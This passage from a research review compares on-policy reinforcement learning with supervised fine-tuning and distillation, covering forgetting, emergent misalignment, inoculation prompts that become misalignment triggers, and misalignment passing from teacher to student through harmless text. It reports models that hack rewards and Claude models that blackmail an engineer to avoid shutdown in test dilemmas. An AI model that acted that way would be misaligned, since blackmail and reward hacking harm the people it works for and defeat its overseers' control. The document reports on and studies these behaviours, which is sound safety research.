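where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The last term is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for every such policy, and the term before it is zero only for the 80–16–4 split, so that split is the closest perfect policy. An annotator who always wrote 8 would produce equally correct data, but a model that copied it would end up at a distance of $\log 50\approx 3.9$.

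Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest solution if each round of training keeps the correct samples and then fits the model to them almost exactly. The proof also assumes that the class of policies has a simple geometry, which neural networks generally lack.

Small gradient steps don't quite reach the closest solution even in the digit example. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, each score changes in proportion to the answer's probability, so the most common correct answer gains fastest. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, it answers 2 about 96% of the time, and its distance from the start is 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the closest policy with the same accuracy. The model has lost some variety, but it is still far closer to its starting point than a copy of the annotator would be.

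### Experiments on forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared GRPO, with no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning on correct examples from other models. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large losses on those benchmarks.

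To look for the cause of forgetting, they used a small network that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They retrained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The retrained network's KL divergence from the original on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

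They also fine-tuned the small network on labels drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting model's, which they could calculate exactly. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. On-policy sampling is therefore one way to keep a model close to where it started, but a fixed dataset can do the same if its answers are already close to the model's own.

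In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their supervised data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how much Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy changed, in percentage points, on the task it was trained on and on average across the other tasks.

| Trained on | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
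|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

Both groups tested which part of reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers retained as much as GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones. An offline method that used wrong answers forgot roughly as much as fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except to Llama models trained on instruction following. They also replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE to remove the group comparison. Both groups conclude that the protection comes from on-policy data. The REINFORCE test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because REINFORCE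 learned much less arithmetic than GRPO, and on instruction following it learned about as much but forgot twice as much.

Neither paper directly shows that alignment survives training. The closest thing to a safety test in *RL's Razor* is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, one built from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But they averaged the results with those for maths and other skills, so a model could stop refusing some harmful requests while the average stayed about the same.

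### When a model's own outputs don't help

In the same study, training on a model's own responses also caused severe forgetting when the responses came from a single batch. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them for two epochs (passes through the data). Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after this training on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 points after learning from the larger model and 0.3 points after GRPO.

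This seems to conflict with the theory in *RL's Razor*, because keeping only the starting model's correct samples gives the distribution closest to that model among those that are always correct. A model that reproduced those samples in the right proportions should barely have changed. The trained model probably didn't reproduce the proportions, since five responses are too few to show how often the starting model gives each answer, and repeated training on them encourages memorization. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task.

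Two Qwen models trained on new responses written at the start of each epoch matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. The training data therefore has to be refreshed as the model changes, but not at every update.

Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than *RL's Razor* suggests. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 after fine-tuning on its own answers to general knowledge questions. After GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, the same model lost 0.9 points at a divergence of 34.9. A developer relying on divergence alone would have expected more forgetting after GRPO. However, Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, and divergences on different tasks may not be comparable.

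On-policy training can also cause forgetting if the new task is far enough from what the model already does. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. Training on the model's own samples moved the new-task curve and left the old one almost intact, but it preserved the old curve less well as they placed the new task's target further away.

Even perfectly retaining a model's earlier behaviour helps only if that behaviour was good and the reward doesn't favour something worse. Countdown-Code showed that on-policy training can make a rare hack common. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports another unwelcome change, in models given character training, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on a constitution (a written statement of how a model should behave). None of them gave egregiously misaligned answers to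 a standard set of questions, but after the reinforcement learning, between 15.0% and 40.5% of their answers were subtly misaligned, compared with 1.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Some of the subtly misaligned answers were on politically sensitive topics, so the figures don't measure only harmful advice.

### Giving permission to misbehave

Besides causing forgetting, training a model on a narrow subject can make it misbehave in areas far from that subject, which is called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user that the code was insecure. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Apparently it had learned something general about how the assistant behaves.

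Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by explicitly permitting or requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompts. If the prompt says that cheating on tests is allowed, a model can cheat without changing how it behaves towards users in general. Developers then leave that instruction out when they deploy the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reward hacking experiments, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

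Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that the instruction can become a trigger for misalignment. Their inoculated models mostly behaved well without a system prompt, but misbehaved when given the original instruction, and sometimes when given a similar one. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers when prompted to be truthful.

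The researchers suspected that on-policy training would weaken the trigger. A model has little to learn from its own responses to an instruction when it is trained on them with that same instruction. Another model's responses differ in style and content, so training on them changes the model more.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were instructed to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, for example that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. Each model was then fine-tuned on its own false answers or on the other's, always with the instruction in the prompt. Afterward, the models answered open-ended questions unrelated to trivia, such as how to make a quick buck. When the prompt included the instruction to answer falsely, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Qwen's rate was almost the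 same in both cases, at 12.0% after training on its own responses and 12.1% after training on GPT-4.1's.

The table adds their other comparisons, all with the training instruction or a similar one present. In the code and security experiments, the instruction was a statement in the user's message that the bad examples were for teaching.

| Model and training data | Misaligned after its own responses | Misaligned after another model's |
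|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, stricter filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia, longer instruction | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, longer instruction | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | 0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | 1.3% | 3.3% |

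The filters in the trivia experiments may explain part of the difference between models. A model learns almost nothing from an unfiltered copy of its own output, so Dubiński and colleagues discarded every response that contained a word starting with "a". Only 22% of Qwen's responses passed, which by the formula from the digit example puts the data about 1.5 nats from Qwen's own distribution. Qwen's "own" data was therefore no longer typical of Qwen. The stricter filter, which rejected the word "was" and short answers, passed more of Qwen's responses (45%), for a distance of about 0.8 nats.

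Dubiński and colleagues attribute the gap under the stricter filter to GPT-4.1's responses becoming less typical of Qwen. But the rate for GPT-4.1's responses only fell from 12.1% to 11.5% between the two filters, while the rate for Qwen's own responses fell from 12.0% to 2.3%. It seems more likely that Qwen's own responses became more typical of it, although the second dataset was also smaller.

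A finer test supports the idea that how far answers are from what a model would write itself matters more than which model wrote them. Dubiński and colleagues collected false answers from five models and sorted them by how likely the model being trained was to write them. As the answers became less likely, misalignment under the instruction rose from 0.2% to 8.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 2.7% to 15.8% for Qwen, then levelled off.

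Without inoculation, training a model on its own bad responses instead of another model's did not consistently reduce misalignment. GPT-4.1 was misaligned less often after training on its own insecure code than on Claude's (28.7% against 57.7%), but more often after training on its own bad security advice than on Qwen's (76.8% against 56.3%).

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a batch of responses written in advance, so they only approximate reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the permissive instruction in place both while the model wrote each new response and while it trained on that response. When they instead added the instruction to finished episodes before fine-tuning on them, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tasks. This fits the results for foreign text, since the model had not written those responses under that instruction. But their models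 also reasoned before answering, and training on reasoning reduced triggered misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, though not in Qwen.

### A misaligned teacher and harmless text

On-policy distillation can make an aligned student badly misaligned, even though it uses the student's own text at every step. This contrasts with the results so far, which might suggest that a model's own text is the safer choice.

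In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In an earlier experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misalignment spreads the same way when the student writes the text.

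Each teacher was a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. Each student started from the original, aligned model and trained on harmless prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated the teacher's responses after a filter removed anything misaligned. In off-policy distillation, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in those responses. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own responses, and the teacher scored only the tokens the student chose. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers.

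| Model | General prompts | Maths prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% | – |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% | – |
| Student, supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation misaligns students only by reinforcing the misaligned responses they occasionally write. They removed such responses before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of the samples. After three epochs, the students were as misaligned as those trained without the filter.

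Some algebra suggests how harmless text can carry the trait. The teacher and the student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's fine-tuning has moved it to $\theta_0+\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is small, the loss in either form of distillation is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta_0-\Delta)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0-\Delta)$$

where $\theta$ is the student's parameters and the matrix $F$ measures how strongly parameter changes affect the token probabilities on the training text. The student's first step is proportional to $F\Delta$. Because $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ is never negative, this step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A change that makes the student's probabilities on a harmless summary more like the teacher's can therefore also make its medical advice more like the teacher's. The two forms of distillation differ only in whose text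 determines $F$, which is why they might transfer similar amounts. On maths problems the teacher and student may predict nearly the same tokens, which would make the step small. A teacher that misbehaves 83% of the time has probably moved too far for the approximation to be accurate, but it gives the right picture of the early steps.

In another experiment, with Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues found that the student's misalignment depended much more on which teacher supplied the probabilities than on which model wrote the text. One model had learned to give bad medical tutoring and the other to write bad summaries about sport. With the medical tutor as teacher, the student gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on the tutor's own text and 51.7% when trained on the sports model's text. With the sports model as teacher and the tutor's text, the rate was 12.8%.

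Distinguishing who writes the training text from who judges it resolves the apparent conflict with *Conditional misalignment*. Dubiński and colleagues changed who wrote the text but not how it was judged, because supervised fine-tuning treats every token in the dataset as correct. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher judges it. Training on text close to what the student would write can reduce accidental changes, but a misaligned teacher's judgements of that text can still move the student in a harmful direction.

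The explanation in *RL's Razor* does not fully apply to distillation. On-policy reinforcement learning can stay near the starting model because several policies earn full reward and it can settle on a close one. In distillation, the only perfect solution is to match the teacher's probabilities everywhere. Starting with text close to the student's own can affect how quickly the student reaches that solution, but it does not change the solution.

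The same mechanism can repair a misaligned model. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought misalignment back down to near its original level. Developers who use distillation should therefore test the teacher's behaviour, because knowing that a dataset is clean is little help in predicting what the student will inherit.

### Training on documents and advice

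Alignment training often aims for the kind of broad change that researchers tried to avoid in the previous experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for data that would improve a model's behavior in situations unlike the training examples. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

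Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well, which lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. They then sampled new responses with an added system prompt that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and removed the prompt before training. Training on responses from the best such prompt lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant refused to misbehave in both datasets, but in the second it more often explained its refusal in terms of its values.

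Removing the prompt works in the opposite way to inoculation. An inoculation prompt stays in the training data to account for bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't adopt it elsewhere. Here the prompt produces good behaviour and is then removed, so the model learns to behave that way without being asked. Claude wrote the responses, but they differed from what it would typically have written without the prompt, and the improvement depended on that difference.

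A smaller dataset did even better. In it, users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, so the assistant has no chance to misbehave in the way the test measures. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and revised the users' questions, answered them with a guiding system prompt, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misaligned actions to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewriting.

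So the model in training had also written the advice, but calling the data on-policy would be misleading because the last draft depended on instructions and a text that the model doesn't see when it answers a user. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare it with equally good advice from another model, so the experiment can't show whether Claude's authorship mattered. The results do show that unedited samples of a model's own good behaviour can be much less useful than edited ones.

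They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. Language models wrote these texts, which resemble articles and fiction more than conversations with a user. Training on a large collection of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The benefit lasted through later on-policy training. Kutasov and colleagues trained some copies of a smaller Claude model on the documents, then put all the copies through the same reinforcement learning. The copies trained on the documents stayed ahead throughout. One would expect this if on-policy training stays close to its starting point, but the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would train the same copies on coding tasks with a loophole in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents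 would keep a model from learning to exploit one.
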